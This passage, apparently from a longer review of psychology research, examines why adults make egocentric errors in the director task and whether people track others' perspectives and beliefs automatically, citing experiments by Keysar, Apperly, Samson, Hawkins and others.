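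People can ignore the hidden objects when explicitly told to. In Apperly's experiment, they did much better when told to discount every slot with a grey background than when told to consider the director. The warning in Wang's experiment gave participants a reason to adopt the same policy, but they did not adopt it. Wang and colleagues therefore attributed the failure to Apperly's last step. Listeners seem to know that they should take the speaker into account, but often do not work out how.

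The warning may have had some effect, since people who heard only the warning made errors on 21.04% of trials, compared with 37.67% for people who heard neither part. With about 25 people per version and large differences between individuals, an experiment could miss a real effect of that size. But Wang and colleagues ran an analysis that weighs the evidence for an effect against the evidence for none, and it favoured no effect by about 28 to 1. The evidence that the demonstration makes people more consistent is weaker than the evidence that it helps them reach a first correct answer. After that answer, the only reliable difference was between people who got both parts and those who got neither.

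A more serious concern is that the demonstration may have taught some people simply to skip the slots the director cannot see, like the people who followed a rule in Apperly's experiment. Wang and colleagues replaced nine participants based on their accounts of how they did the task, mostly because they described strategies unrelated to theory of mind. This helps, but it relies on participants noticing and reporting what they did. The fall in errors from 56% to 5% shows that nearly everyone could do what the task required, but it is less clear that they all did so by thinking about the director more often.

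The error rate without any demonstration also varied a good deal, so no single figure describes how often adults fail to use the ability. It was 55.84% in the first experiment and 37.67% in the second, though participants heard the same words. Legg's participants, who read their instructions online, made egocentric errors on only 15.8% of trials with opaque barriers.

### Children, adolescents and adults

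Children make more egocentric errors than adults. To see where the difference arises, Epley, Morewedge and Keysar tracked the eye movements of both groups in a version of the director task. They reported in *Perspective taking in children and adults* (2004) that both groups were equally quick to interpret an instruction from their own point of view. Adults were quicker to correct that interpretation and look at the object the director meant, while children sometimes failed to correct it and chose the object hidden from the director.

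On this account, adults still start with an egocentric reading but are better at correcting it. In *Egocentrism and Automatic Perspective Taking in Children and Adults*, Surtees and Apperly found a similar pattern in a simpler task, in which 136 people (adults and children aged 6 to 10) judged what somebody else could see. Everyone found the judgement harder when the other person's perspective differed from their own. Older participants did better overall, but their own perspective interfered as much as it did for younger ones.

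Adolescents provide a cleaner comparison, because nobody doubts that a 16-year-old understands that other people see different things. In *Online usage of theory of mind continues to develop in late adolescence* (2010), Iroise Dumontheil, Apperly and Sarah-Jayne Blakemore tested 177 girls and women aged 7 to 27. Each did one version of the task with a director and another with a rule to ignore objects on a grey background. Performance improved at a similar rate in both versions up to the ages of 14 to 17. Adolescents of that age followed the rule as well as adults did, but were worse at taking account of the director.

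This study provides some of the best evidence that using theory of mind can develop separately from having it. The older adolescents had the concept and could ignore a tempting object when a rule told them to, so neither a missing concept nor weak self-control explains why they did worse than adults. Some part of applying another person's perspective was still improving. However, the study compared different people at each age and included only girls and women.

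### Mental load and the director's preferences

If using theory of mind takes effort, people should do it less when they have little effort to spare. Lin, Keysar and Epley tested this in two experiments in *Reflexively mindblind* (2010). The first compared people with different working memory capacities, meaning how much information a person can keep available while using it. People with a lower capacity were less effective at using what they knew about a speaker to interpret her instructions. In the second, people were also less effective when they had to do another task that demanded attention at the same time.

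The second experiment is particularly useful because a distracting task does not take away people's understanding that others have minds, so a drop in performance must come from how they use that understanding. Lin, Keysar and Epley concluded that people apply their own knowledge reflexively and consider the speaker's only as far as their mental resources allow. Ryskin et al. (2014) cite three other studies that connect adults' sensitivity to perspective with working memory or with inhibition, the ability to hold back a tempting response.

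This does not establish that thinking about minds takes more effort than other thinking. A 2015 study cited by Legg and colleagues showed that a distracting task also makes people worse at following the rule about barriers. Part of the effort may come from searching crowded shelves and rejecting a good match, which people have to do with either a director or a rule. A study of load can show that people sometimes fail to use an ability they have. To show that taking the director's perspective itself requires effort, it would have to find that load hurts people's performance more with a director than with a rule.

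Information about the director can also affect people's choices. Monk, Colbert and colleagues (2020), in *Emotion and liking*, told 164 participants before each set of shelves what the director liked or disliked. For example, he might like cats and then ask for "the animal" when he and the participant could both see a cat but only the participant could see a dog. People were more accurate when he liked the shared object or disliked the hidden one than when he disliked the shared object or liked the hidden one.

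A listener who made full use of the director's view would not have needed to know his preferences, because he could not ask for something he could not see. People seem to have treated his preferences as a clue to his meaning, although the barriers already showed what he meant. They were clearly thinking about the director's mind in some way, but they gave weight to what he liked when they only needed to consider what he could see.

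Accuracy also rose when the director's expression clashed with his preferences, for example when he smiled near an object he disliked. Monk and colleagues suggested that the clash may have reminded people that his perspective differed from theirs. Neither effect appeared in response times, so the explanation remains tentative.

### Culture

Shali Wu and Boaz Keysar asked in 2007 whether people from some cultures use another person's perspective more readily than people from other cultures. Psychologists often describe China as collectivist, meaning that people think of themselves largely through their relations with others, and the United States as individualist. *The Effect of Culture on Perspective Taking* compared 20 Chinese and 20 American participants in the game with the shelves, each playing in their native language. On critical trials there were two identical objects, such as candles,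 and the director could see only one.

The Americans often looked at the hidden candle, and some asked which one the director meant, even though she could see only one. The Chinese participants did this far less. After hearing the word, the Americans took a median of 3.8 seconds to touch the right object, and the Chinese participants took 2.8 seconds. Wu and Keysar saw this as evidence that the Chinese participants were more attuned to their partner's perspective.

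*How culture influences perspective taking* (Wu, Barr and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the eye movements to find when the difference between the groups appeared. Both groups were equally drawn to the hidden candle at first. They diverged only 600 to 1,400 milliseconds after it began to attract looks, when the Chinese participants turned away from it sooner. If the Chinese participants had combined the director's perspective with her words from the start, they should have looked at the candle less from the first moment. As with adults and children, the groups differed in how well they corrected a first interpretation that they shared.

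A later comparison found no such difference. In *Perspective-taking across cultures*, Wang, Tseng and colleagues (2019) tested 31 British and 31 Taiwanese adults, matched for age, sex and education. Participants' own perspectives interfered with their performance to a similar degree in both groups. The researchers calculated that 26 participants in total would have given them a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in 2007.

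This study differed from Wu and Keysar's. The participants came from different countries, and they followed recorded instructions from directors pictured on a screen instead of working with a live partner. A cultural difference might appear only when a real person is waiting for an answer. But Wu and Keysar tested 20 people in each group, and the larger study makes it hard to treat a cultural difference as established. None of this research suggests that either group lacks the ability. Kessler, Cao and colleagues found in 2014 that Chinese and Western adults use the same basic methods to judge what another person sees, tracing a line of sight in simple cases and imagining themselves in the other person's position in harder ones.

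The 2019 study also included a second director, who stood on the participant's side and could see everything. When he asked for "the small ball", the right choice was the smallest ball, even if the first director could not see it. People in both groups were still distracted by the ball that would have been right from the first director's more limited view. They seem to have considered her view even though nobody had asked them to at that moment and doing so could only hinder them.

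## Tasks in which nobody asks people to consider another mind

The British and Taiwanese participants had a reason to keep the first director's view in mind, because she might give the next instruction. It would be more surprising if people tracked someone's view when they had no use for it. Psychologists call a mental process automatic if it runs whether or not a person needs it and is hard to stop, as when literate adults see a word and cannot help reading it. If adults track other minds automatically, a listener always has the director's view available, and his egocentric errors must arise later, when he has to use it.

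### An unexpected question about a belief

In *Is belief reasoning automatic?* (2006), Apperly, Riggs and colleagues showed students videos in which a man hid an object in one of two boxes. A woman looked into both boxes, marked the one she thought held the object, and left the room. While she was away, the man swapped the boxes, so she had a false belief about where the object was. At the end, the students had to point to the box that held the object. They could tell from the woman's marker where the object was at first, but they didn't need to know what she believed after the swap.

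The video stopped three, six or nine seconds after the swap, and the students had to confirm or reject a sentence. The sentence could be about what the woman thought ("She thinks that it's in the box on the left") or about the facts ("It's true that it's in the box on the right"). Many other trials contained different events or questions, so the students could not easily predict what would come next.

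The 24 students in this group took reliably longer to respond to sentences about the woman's belief than to the other sentences. Two other groups were told beforehand to keep track of where she thought the object was. They saw the same videos and responded to both kinds of sentence equally fast, so the belief sentences were no harder in themselves. The first group had apparently not worked out what the woman believed until a sentence required it. Back and Apperly later reached the same conclusion about true beliefs in *Two sources of evidence on the non-automaticity of true and false belief* (2010).

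The students might instead have worked out the belief at once and then forgotten it. Cohen and German (2009) asked about the belief sooner after the event, and argued that people do register beliefs without instructions. In the original experiment, waiting nine seconds to ask the question instead of three made no difference, so if this explanation is right, the students must have forgotten the belief very quickly.

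Apperly, Samson and Humphreys (2009), in *Studies of adults can inform accounts of theory of mind development*, expect that people with attention to spare will often infer someone's beliefs without being told to, if those beliefs help to explain what that person is doing. Readers fill in what a story leaves unsaid in much the same way. On this view, people can use theory of mind spontaneously without using it automatically.

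### The dot task

The best-known evidence for automatic tracking concerns what other people see, which is simpler to track than what they believe. Samson, Apperly and colleagues (2010), in *Seeing it their way*, showed people pictures of a room with red dots on the walls and a computer-drawn figure in the middle, facing left or right. Participants could see every dot, but the figure could not see any behind it. Before each picture, participants saw a word indicating whether to judge their own view or the figure's, and then a digit. They had to say whether the digit matched the number of dots visible from that view.

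Suppose a participant has to judge whether the digit 2 matches the number of dots she sees, and the picture has one dot in front of the figure and one behind it. The right answer is yes. In the first experiment, 16 people took 48 milliseconds longer to give this kind of answer when the figure saw fewer dots than they did. Psychologists call this altercentric interference, because another person's view interferes with judging one's own. The opposite effect was larger, as people judging the figure's view took 107 milliseconds longer when their own view differed.

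In this experiment people had to judge the figure's view on half the trials, so they may have found it hard to ignore that view on the others. Samson and colleagues therefore asked 16 new people to judge only their own view and to ignore whatever stood in the middle of the room. They were still 21 milliseconds slower when the figure saw fewer dots than they did. A rectangle in the figure's place caused no such delay, although the dots were in the same positions.

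Samson and colleagues concluded that people rapidly work out what others see, without meaning to. They avoided the word "automatic", partly because the cue "you" before every picture might itself have made people think of the figure.

### Arrows, barriers and dragons

A figure that faces left also draws attention to the left. Santiesteban, Catmur and colleagues suggested in *Avatars and Arrows* that this shift of attention was enough to explain the delay. On their account, people register the number of dots on that side, which conflicts with the total they have to report. They don't have to think about what the figure sees. The rectangle would have had no effect because it did not point anywhere.

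They tested this by replacing the figure with an arrow of similar size and colouring. Their second experiment copied the design of the experiment with the rectangle, so people judged only their own view throughout.

| Extra time to report one's own view when the numbers differed | Figure | Control object |
|---|---|---|
| Samson and colleagues, judging both views in mixed order | 48 ms | not used |
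| Samson and colleagues, judging only one's own view | 21 ms | no reliable delay (rectangle) |
| Santiesteban and colleagues, judging both views in mixed order | 62 ms | 58 ms (arrow) |
| Santiesteban and colleagues, judging only one's own view | 35 ms | 33 ms (arrow) |

People may treat arrows as if arrows could see. Santiesteban and colleagues found that the arrow slowed people who had not yet seen the figure, so those people had not carried the idea over from the figure. The researchers could not rule out that people bring the habit from everyday life, but they doubted that anyone could test this. Cecilia Heyes, who worked on the arrow study, uses the word "submentalizing" for general processes, such as shifts of attention, that can let people handle social situations without thinking about minds. Marshall, Gollwitzer and Santos (2018), in *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?*,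 used a different measure and also found equal interference in social and non-social conditions.

The results with arrows show that a shift of attention can produce the delay, but not that it does so when the figure is a person. A better test keeps the person but blocks their view of the dots. Langton (2018), in *I Don't See It Your Way*, ran this test with photographs of people and then with a live person, and the interference remained when barriers hid the dots from them. Other researchers have found that the interference disappears when the figure's view is blocked. Results also conflict in experiments where the figure wears goggles that participants know to be either clear or opaque.

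Some researchers think both domain-general processes and mindreading affect how people respond. In *Both the domain-general and the mentalising processes affect visual perspective taking*, Pesimena and Soranzo used a dragon that faced one way while its arrow-shaped tail pointed the other, so it gave no clear direction. The delay disappeared, but people still made more errors when the dragon's view differed from theirs. Pesimena and Soranzo took these errors as a sign of mindreading.

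In *Submentalizing* (2024), Gardner and Thorn offered another explanation of the errors. They think people sometimes lose track of whose view they are supposed to report. They showed the room first and the digit last, so the figure was no longer on the screen when people answered. In a direct comparison, the usual order delayed answers by 83 milliseconds and the new order caused no delay. People made the extra errors with both orders, but the errors also occurred with arrows, and they depended on people having to judge both views during the experiment. Westra and colleagues had reported a similar result in *Beyond avatars and arrows* (2021), where an unfamiliar shape, described as either an alien or a mineral formation, caused interference only when people had to judge both views.

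This explains the errors well. The evidence about the delay is less conclusive. The new order gave people more than a second to resolve any conflict before the digit appeared, so even if they briefly registered what the figure saw, that might no longer have slowed them down.

### A simpler task for newly sighted children

In the usual dot task, people must remember a digit and a point of view, and often must switch between views. In *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* (2022), Rubio-Fernandez, Long and colleagues suspected that these demands caused the interference. They used photographs of a man between two walls, with one or two dots in view. For the first 40 pictures, participants pressed a key to report how many dots they could see, and the instructions did not mention what the man saw. For the next 40, they reported how many dots the man could see.

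The participants, all in India, were 90 schoolchildren aged 5 to 10, 30 adults, and five girls aged 9 to 18 who had been blind from birth until surgeons removed their cataracts. The girls had seen little or nothing of other people's faces and movements in early childhood. They should still automatically track what others see if people do this from birth, but they might not if the habit comes from years of watching others.

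The man's view did not reliably slow any of the three groups during the first half. In the second half, the schoolchildren's own view interfered with their judgements of his. This interference was strongest among the youngest and had disappeared by age 10. One of the five girls showed the same interference. The adults were slower to report the man's view than their own, but the delay was not notably greater when the two views differed.

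Rubio-Fernandez and colleagues concluded that the interference in earlier experiments may reflect limits on memory and attention. They also asked how often it could occur in everyday life if it appears only when people are switching views and remembering a description. Switching cannot be the whole explanation, since people in two of the experiments in the table were slower even though they never switched. But they did have to remember a digit, which may have contributed.

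The girls' results are weak evidence about whether the tendency is innate. Sighted adults also showed no interference in this task, so its absence in the girls cannot be attributed to their early blindness. The sample was also very small, at five people, and the researchers treated this part of the study as exploratory.

### The bystander's belief

In 2010, Ágnes Kovács, Ernő Téglás and Ansgar Endress reported an effect like the one in the dot task, but for beliefs. Adults watched films in which a ball rolled around a table and behind a small screen while a cartoon character watched. The character left, and in some films the ball moved while the character was away. The character then returned, the screen dropped, and participants pressed a button as soon as they saw the ball. The ball was there half the time, regardless of what had happened before, and the character's beliefs were irrelevant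 to the task.

People took longer to respond to the ball when they did not expect it to be behind the screen, but the delay was shorter if the character had last seen it go there. Kovács and her colleagues concluded that people had automatically registered the character's belief, and that it had affected them almost as if it were their own.

In 2015, Phillips, Ong and colleagues, in *A second look at automatic theory of mind*, repeated the experiment three times and got this result each time. They also found that people tended to be slower when both the participant and the character expected the ball than when only the participant did, which the theory did not predict. The same pattern appeared when people had to respond to the ball's absence, which should have reversed it, and even when a wall kept the character from seeing the ball at all.

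The cause seems to have been an attention check. Kovács and her colleagues had asked participants to press another key when the character left, which happened after about 11, 13 or 17 seconds, depending on who was supposed to believe what. People respond more slowly when they have just made another response, so a late departure would delay their reaction to the ball.

Phillips and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

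- They moved the check to the character's return, which happened at the same time in every film. The pattern disappeared.
- They removed the character and had people respond to a light bulb that came on at the times when it used to leave. The pattern came back.
- They put the character back and varied the timing of the bulb independently of its beliefs. The beliefs now had no reliable effect, and people took about 10 to 12 milliseconds longer for each second later that the bulb came on.

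Phillips and colleagues produced the effect without a character and removed it with the character present, which makes their reply much stronger than the arrows were as a reply to the dot task. They did not claim to have shown that adults never track beliefs automatically. But they knew of only one other experiment suggesting that adults do, and they thought that was too little evidence to conclude it.

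### A fast tracker and a slow reasoner

In 2009, Apperly and Butterfill proposed that people have two systems for dealing with other minds, because theory of mind has to meet two conflicting demands. It has to be quick enough to keep up with a conversation or a contest, but flexible enough for a juror to consider any belief a defendant might have had. They suggested that a fast system meets the first demand by tracking only a few simple things, while a slower one can reason about any belief but takes effort.

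They based this on research into number. Infants of 14 months who see two or three objects go into a box tend to search for all of them, but if they see four go in, they tend to search only once. Adults can still judge sets of up to three or four exactly when the experimenter disrupts their counting or gives them too little time to count. Adults seem to have kept the infant system and added a more powerful one. Apperly and Butterfill call such restrictions "signature limits", and researchers can use them to work out which system someone is relying on.

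On their account, the fast system tracks simpler states that guide what people do in a similar way to beliefs, without representing beliefs in full. Surtees, Samson and Apperly (2016), in *Unintentional perspective-taking calculates whether something is seen*, found that people unintentionally work out whether someone sees an object but not how it looks to them. This may be one limit of the fast system.

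The proposal would explain how a listener could track the director's view and still reach for the wrong candle. The fast system might register that the director sees two of the three candles, but the slow system has to infer from this which one she means, and may not do so in time, or at all. In Apperly's three steps, the listener would have worked out the director's perspective without effort but failed to use it.

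Some evidence about mental effort fits this division. Doing a second task at the same time makes listeners worse at using what they know about a speaker, but a 2010 experiment found that it did not suppress the interference in the dot task. However, arrows also attract attention with little effort, so this result does not show that the fast process has anything to do with minds.

Researchers still dispute whether the fast tracker exists. The answer matters for the director task because attention cues could not replace the tracker there. A director facing the shelves faces the open and closed compartments alike, so a listener could not tell from the direction of her gaze which candles she can see. Without a fast tracker, the listener would have to work that out deliberately, and he might make some of his errors because he never did.

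## Experiments that question whether the errors are failures

In 2000, Keysar and his colleagues suggested that the errors occur because listeners start from their own view and consider the director's only to correct themselves. Later experiments contradicted this explanation. Critics have also argued that the game itself causes many of the errors, because the director's words are misleading and the situation is artificial.

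### The same object, shared or hidden

Keysar's early experiments could not test this because they did not compare the same object in an open slot and in a blocked one. Two teams soon made that comparison. Nadig and Sedivy (2002), in *Evidence of Perspective-Taking Constraints in Children's On-Line Reference Resolution*, tested children aged 5 and 6. Heller and Brown-Schmidt (2023), in *The Multiple Perspectives Theory of Mental States in Communication*, cite the study as evidence that if a listener can see two glasses and the speaker only one, the listener quickly settles on the glass they can both see. The children also took account of their partner's view when speaking, although children make more egocentric errors than adults in the director task.

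In *The effects of common ground and perspective on domains of referential interpretation*, Hanna, Tanenhaus and Trueswell (2003) tested adults with coloured shapes. The director sat out of sight, and the two players first talked about which shapes they both had. The director then gave an instruction such as "put the blue circle above the red triangle" when the listener had two identical red triangles. If both triangles were shared, listeners looked at them equally often. If only the listener knew about one of them, listeners looked more at the shared one from the earliest moments and chose it faster. They still looked at the private triangle more than at an unrelated private shape. Knowing the director's view therefore affected listeners immediately but did not stop them from considering the private triangle.

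However, "the red triangle" is an odd thing to say to someone who can see two. Listeners might start from their own view, notice that the phrase fits both triangles, and only then consider the director's view. To rule this out, Heller, Grodner and Tanenhaus used instructions that made sense from the listener's view (*The role of perspective in identifying domains of reference*, 2008).

One of their displays contained a big duck, a small duck, a big box and a small box. If the speaker can see all four, a listener who hears "pick up the big..." does not yet know whether she means the duck or the box. But if she cannot see the small box, the word "big" is enough to identify the duck, because people mostly use "big" to distinguish an object from a smaller one of the same kind, and she sees only one box. A listener who considered only his own view would still have to wait for the noun.

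The 16 listeners did not wait for the noun, which began about 320 milliseconds after the adjective on average. When the small box was hidden from the speaker, looks at the duck rose about as early as with only one pair of objects. When both players could see all four objects, looks at the duck fell behind within 200 to 300 milliseconds of the start of "big", because the listeners could not yet choose between the duck and the box. Listeners had not blocked out the hidden box, since after hearing "duck" they looked at it more than at an unrelated object in the same position. They reached for the wrong object on only one trial.

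This is good evidence that adults can use a speaker's view within a fraction of a second, without any question or puzzling instruction to prompt them. But all of them had practised the speaker's role, and on three other trials the speaker's words reminded them that she could not see everything.

### Buckets and buckles

Barr, who worked on Keysar's original experiments, accepts that listeners do not start from their own view alone, but he thinks the early effects show less than they appear to. Listeners know which objects the speaker can see before she says anything, so they can look at those objects in anticipation. If they are still looking at them when she speaks, they may seem to be using her view to interpret her words when they are not. Barr compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are the same length.

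He tested the idea in 2008 with words that begin alike. Listeners saw four pictures, one of which was either a buckle or a stepladder, and heard "Click on the bucket". People glance at a buckle more than at a stepladder because the first part of "bucket" also fits "buckle". Some listeners believed that the speaker could not see the buckle or stepladder. If they used this belief to interpret the word as they heard it, the buckle should have attracted fewer extra looks, because they had less reason to expect her to mention it.

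Before the word could have had any effect, listeners looked at the fourth picture about 20% of the time if they believed the speaker could see it and about 5% if they did not, so they were clearly thinking about what she might refer to. Yet as they heard the word, the buckle attracted about as many extra looks in both cases. Barr found the same result in two more experiments. In one of them, another group heard "empty the bucket", where the verb rules out a buckle, and the extra looks declined. Listeners can evidently use some kinds of context to narrow down a word while they are hearing it, but in these experiments they did not use the speaker's view to do so. Barr calls this pattern anticipation without integration.

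Barr then read the values off the graphs published by Hanna and colleagues and found a similar pattern. For about the first 600 milliseconds, the second red triangle attracted the same number of extra looks whether it was shared or private. This is suggestive, but he did not have the data for a statistical test.

Sarah Brown-Schmidt and Joy Hanna objected that Barr's listeners heard recordings instead of talking to a live partner, so they had no chance to build common ground. Barr's answer is convincing. His listeners' beliefs about what the speaker could see strongly affected where they looked beforehand, so the common ground was not too weak to matter.

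Barr's account explains the duck experiment less well. The big duck and the big box were both always visible to the speaker, so a general preference for shared objects would have favored both equally. Heller and colleagues also checked where people were looking before "big" could have had an effect, and found no difference between the conditions. In one experiment, Cane and colleagues (2016) found the reverse of Barr's pattern. Their listeners did not anticipate the shared object, but did use the speaker's perspective once they heard the object's name.

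Barr returned to adjectives like "big" with a new task in a 2025 paper with Sirniö and colleagues, *Perspective conflict disrupts pragmatic inference in real-time language comprehension*. The speaker and listener looked at the same screen. The speaker planned her description and turned away, and one picture changed before she spoke. The listener therefore knew that her description was out of date, much like Maxi's belief about his chocolate in the false-belief task.

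In the second of two experiments, 32 listeners each saw 48 critical displays. They chose fastest, in 963 milliseconds on average, when there was one pair of different-sized objects both before and after the change. When there were two pairs both times, they took 1,034 milliseconds. They were slowest, at 1,075 and 1,088 milliseconds, when one display had one pair and the other had two. If listeners were combining the two views, these times should have fallen between the other two. No existing theory predicted this result, including Barr's own from 2008. Barr and colleagues suggest that listeners either put off such inferences when they notice a conflict, or cannot work through two incompatible views at once.

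These results do not overturn the experiment with the duck. The speaker in that experiment was unaware of an object, whereas this one had a false belief about what was on the screen, which may be harder to keep in mind while listening. A follow-up by Heller's team in 2016 had results similar to those of the first study. But Hanna's team had reported early use in another experiment, in which the speaker had a false belief because an experimenter had given her the wrong name for an object. Barr and colleagues think hearing the wrong name may have made the difference.

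The listeners in the 2025 study chose the right picture on 99.9% of critical trials. Much of the debate about timing is over whether people use a speaker's view within the first half-second or slightly later. Research on this question has shown that listeners are not purely egocentric at first, but it cannot explain why people in other experiments picked up an object that the director did not know about.

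### When the words fit the wrong object

In Keysar's first experiments, the hidden object always fitted the director's words better than the shared one did. For example, the smallest of three candles is the best match for "the small candle". Heller and colleagues suggested that this explains the errors, because how well a description fits is usually one of the most reliable clues to what a speaker means. This clue pointed to the wrong object in Keysar's game but agreed with the speaker's perspective in the experiment with the duck.

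Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, found that errors depended heavily on the objects. They ran a version of the game online, with the wording and the eight pairs of objects from Keysar's 2003 experiment. In one pair, both players could see a whiteboard eraser and only the listener could see a pencil eraser. When the director asked for "the eraser", six of eight listeners chose the hidden one. None of six listeners made an error when the director asked for "the glasses", meaning a pair of sunglasses, and the hidden object was a glasses case. A separate group rated how well each description fitted each object, and errors were more common when the description fitted the hidden object better.

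This makes one of Keysar's measures, the share of listeners who made at least one error, look less impressive. That share was 71% in the original experiment and 93% in this repetition, but a single difficult pair could lead nearly everyone to make an error. Without the three hardest pairs, the share in the repetition fell to 43%.

Barr explains why Keysar's team chose hidden objects that fit the director's description better than the visible ones. If both objects fit equally well, listeners have to consider the director's view to choose, so a right choice may show only that they consider it when they must. Barr also points out that egocentric behaviour persists when the fit is equal. In Wu and Keysar's comparison of Chinese and American listeners, 65% of the Americans asked something like "which candle?" at least once, although the director could see only one.

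The online study by Legg's team, which included both kinds of trial, also bears on this. With opaque barriers, egocentric errors were about twice as common when the hidden object fitted better as when the two fitted equally well. But this need not be an effect of fit, because people who ignored the barriers would be right half the time by luck when the objects fitted equally well. Both error rates are what one would expect if people ignored the barriers on about a fifth of trials. (With the red barriers the gap was larger, so fit may have mattered more there.)

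An object's fit with the director's words also cannot fully excuse the errors. She cannot mean a candle she doesn't know about, however well it matches what she says. If fit still affects the listener's choice, he must either be unsure what she knows, which would be a misjudgement about her, or give too little weight to what he knows about her view, which would be partial use of theory of mind.

### Ignoring the grey square

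Rubio-Fernández designed a version of the game to test whether listeners were ignoring the blocked slots instead of thinking about the director. She had 21 pairs of students play on two computers. The listener saw four pictures, one of them on a grey square, and the experimenter explained that the grey square was empty on the director's screen.

Halfway through the game, the experimenters secretly moved the grey square on the director's screen, so she could see the picture that was supposed to be hidden. If there was an orange fish and a blue fish, she asked for "the orange fish". But the listener believed that she could see only one fish, so he might wonder why she mentioned its colour.

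Afterwards, 16 of the 21 listeners said they had suspected that the director could sometimes see what was in the grey square, and could give examples. Their eye movements fitted this account, as they looked at the grey square less and less during the first half of the game, then more and more during the second. Another listener noticed the extra detail but thought the director was being helpful. The remaining four noticed nothing odd and said they had tried to ignore the grey square.

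All 21 people clicked on the right pictures. The four who ignored the grey square tried to keep the hidden picture from distracting them. They had thought less about the director than the people who kept glancing at the square, even though they were ideal players by the usual standards of the director task. This is a serious problem for experiments that treat every look at a hidden object as egocentric.

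The results are weaker evidence of how often people use theory of mind to interpret an instruction. The listeners had several chances to notice that something was wrong, and then answered a direct question on a questionnaire about whether they had suspected it. Someone could become suspicious after a few odd descriptions without considering the director's view each time she spoke. So few people ignored the grey square that the study also cannot show how common that strategy is.

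Other researchers have gone further and suggested that people need no theory of mind for the usual task. In 2015, Santiesteban and colleagues replaced the picture of a director with a picture of a camera, and people performed about equally well. Rubio-Fernández replied that neither picture has any mental states to think about, so the comparison doesn't show what people do with a real partner. Apperly found that people make more errors with a director than with an equivalent rule. This is evidence against a purely attentional explanation, because both groups had to ignore the same slots. But Apperly's director was also a drawing, so Rubio-Fernández's objection applies to his study too.

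Rubio-Fernández also thinks that the director task makes people suppress a sensible assumption, since speakers often know about and refer to things they cannot see. A listener who moves the hidden candle may have assumed that the director somehow knew about it. Keysar's second experiment with the bag partly addresses this objection, because listeners made the same error even when they believed that the director was wrong about the bag's contents.

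### What an unscripted director would say

Keysar's directors were also following a script. Tanenhaus writes in *Common ground and perspective-taking in real-time language processing* that speakers in unscripted conversation signal whether they think something is shared or private, and that listeners are very sensitive to these signals. A scripted director may leave them out.

Hawkins and Goodman therefore gave the director's role to ordinary participants, who typed their instructions in a chat box. For 17 pairs of players, the critical instructions from Keysar's script appeared in the box automatically. In another 32 pairs, the director could word every instruction freely. Listeners moved the hidden object on 43% of critical trials with the script and 24% without it.

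Directors who chose their own words were more specific. They mentioned features such as the blue writing on the block, which made it harder to confuse with the hidden one, and none of them used the scripted phrase "the bottom block". Many of the remaining errors came from two pairs of objects, the erasers and a pair of hairbrushes. A director could say "hair brush" instead of "brush", but that still fitted both. Without those two pairs, the error rate fell from 24% to 10%.

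*The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018) reports a larger study of why speakers add detail. It compares this to helping somebody spot your dog in a busy park. Even if you can see only one dog, you might mention its blue collar in case the other person can see more. In the director task, the director can see that some slots are blocked on her side, so she knows that the listener may see objects that she can't.

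In the first experiment, 83 pairs played with a grid of shapes that differed in colour and texture. The speaker described one shape at a time so that the listener could click on it. On half the trials, curtains hid two squares from the speaker but not from the listener. If the target was the only star the speaker could see, for example, the word "star" was enough to pick it out among the shapes visible to her. But speakers used an average of 1.25 more words when there were curtains, mostly to describe the texture and sometimes the colour. They added only 0.56 words when there were no curtains but a second star was visible.

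The objects behind the curtains never had the same shape as the target, so the extra words were never necessary. The speakers added them because of what the listener *might* be able to see. They were clearly using theory of mind spontaneously, since the instructions did not ask them to be more careful when there were curtains. This contrasts with Horton and Keysar's finding that speakers in a hurry did not adapt to their listeners, but the speakers in this experiment could take their time.

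The second experiment reused the objects and procedure from 2003. In the final sample of 116 pairs, listeners made errors on 51% of critical trials when directors used the scripted wording and 20% when directors used their own. Listeners who heard the script also held the mouse over the hidden object longer when it was a possible match, even on trials where they then chose correctly. Listeners with unscripted directors showed no such difference.

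| Share of critical trials on which listeners chose the hidden object | Scripted wording | Director's own wording |
|---|---|---|
| Keysar's experiment with the bag (2003) | 30% | not tested |
| Hawkins and Goodman | 43% | 24% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 51% | 20% |

The errors are therefore easy to reproduce, and were more common online than in Keysar's laboratory. Some people may have misunderstood the drawings of blocked slots on the screen, which would inflate the numbers in both columns. But directors and listeners saw the same drawings in both versions of the second experiment, so such misunderstandings are unlikely to explain the difference between the versions.

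### Errors that come from expecting a careful speaker

A listener who knows that speakers are usually careful can make an error because of his theory of mind. He expects the director to realise that he may see things she cannot, and to choose words that will not mislead him. If she does, he can take the object that best fits her words without checking which slots are blocked. He has thought about the director's mind, at least in the sense that he relies on a belief about how she will behave. But she says "the tape", when a careful speaker would have said "the cassette tape", and he picks the wrong object.

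A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing without looking is in a similar position. She expects drivers to stop, and they nearly always do. If one does not, it would be strange to conclude that she cannot see cars or does not understand drivers.

Hawkins and Goodman put the argument more strongly, writing that the apparent failures are really successes of social reasoning. That goes too far. A listener who reasoned fully about the director would also remember that she does not know about the roll of tape, and so could not be asking for it. A listener who makes the error has used one belief about her mind and neglected another. In the later paper, Hawkins and colleagues argue more modestly that considering someone's view takes effort, and that it can be reasonable to put in less effort when the other person is likely to compensate. They also present a mathematical model of this idea.

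The fall from 51% to 20% fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Listeners who never thought about the director would also do better with "the clear audio cassette tape" than with "the tape", because fewer objects fit the longer description. Across objects and wordings, errors closely followed how well the words fitted one object compared with the other (a correlation of -0.81), but a purely egocentric listener would produce the same pattern.

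The drop in listeners' errors during the game is more relevant. With the two versions combined, the error rate fell from 43% on the first critical trial to 30% on the fourth. Hawkins and colleagues think that listeners learned how careful their partner was and paid more attention to her view when they needed to. The improvement would be hard to explain if people were simply unable to do better. But after each error the game put the object back and prompted the players to try again, so listeners may just have learned that objects in blocked slots are never the right answer. Directors may also have become clearer when they could use their own words.

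In a pilot experiment, an assistant deliberately gave vague instructions in the simple game with shapes, such as "circle" when there was one shared circle and one that only the listener could see. Listeners almost never chose the wrong circle, so vague wording is not enough to cause errors. Hawkins and colleagues think the simpler game made it easy to keep track of the speaker's view, so listeners had little reason to save effort. But the hidden circle fitted the word no better than the shared one did, so the result supports the objection about fit equally well.

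Some of the errors with unscripted directors are still hard to explain away. Three of the eight sets of objects accounted for most of them, and the brushes were the worst. The director was not careless, because she could not have known which details would distinguish her brush from one she had never seen. But the listener could have worked out from the panel which brush she meant, however little she said.

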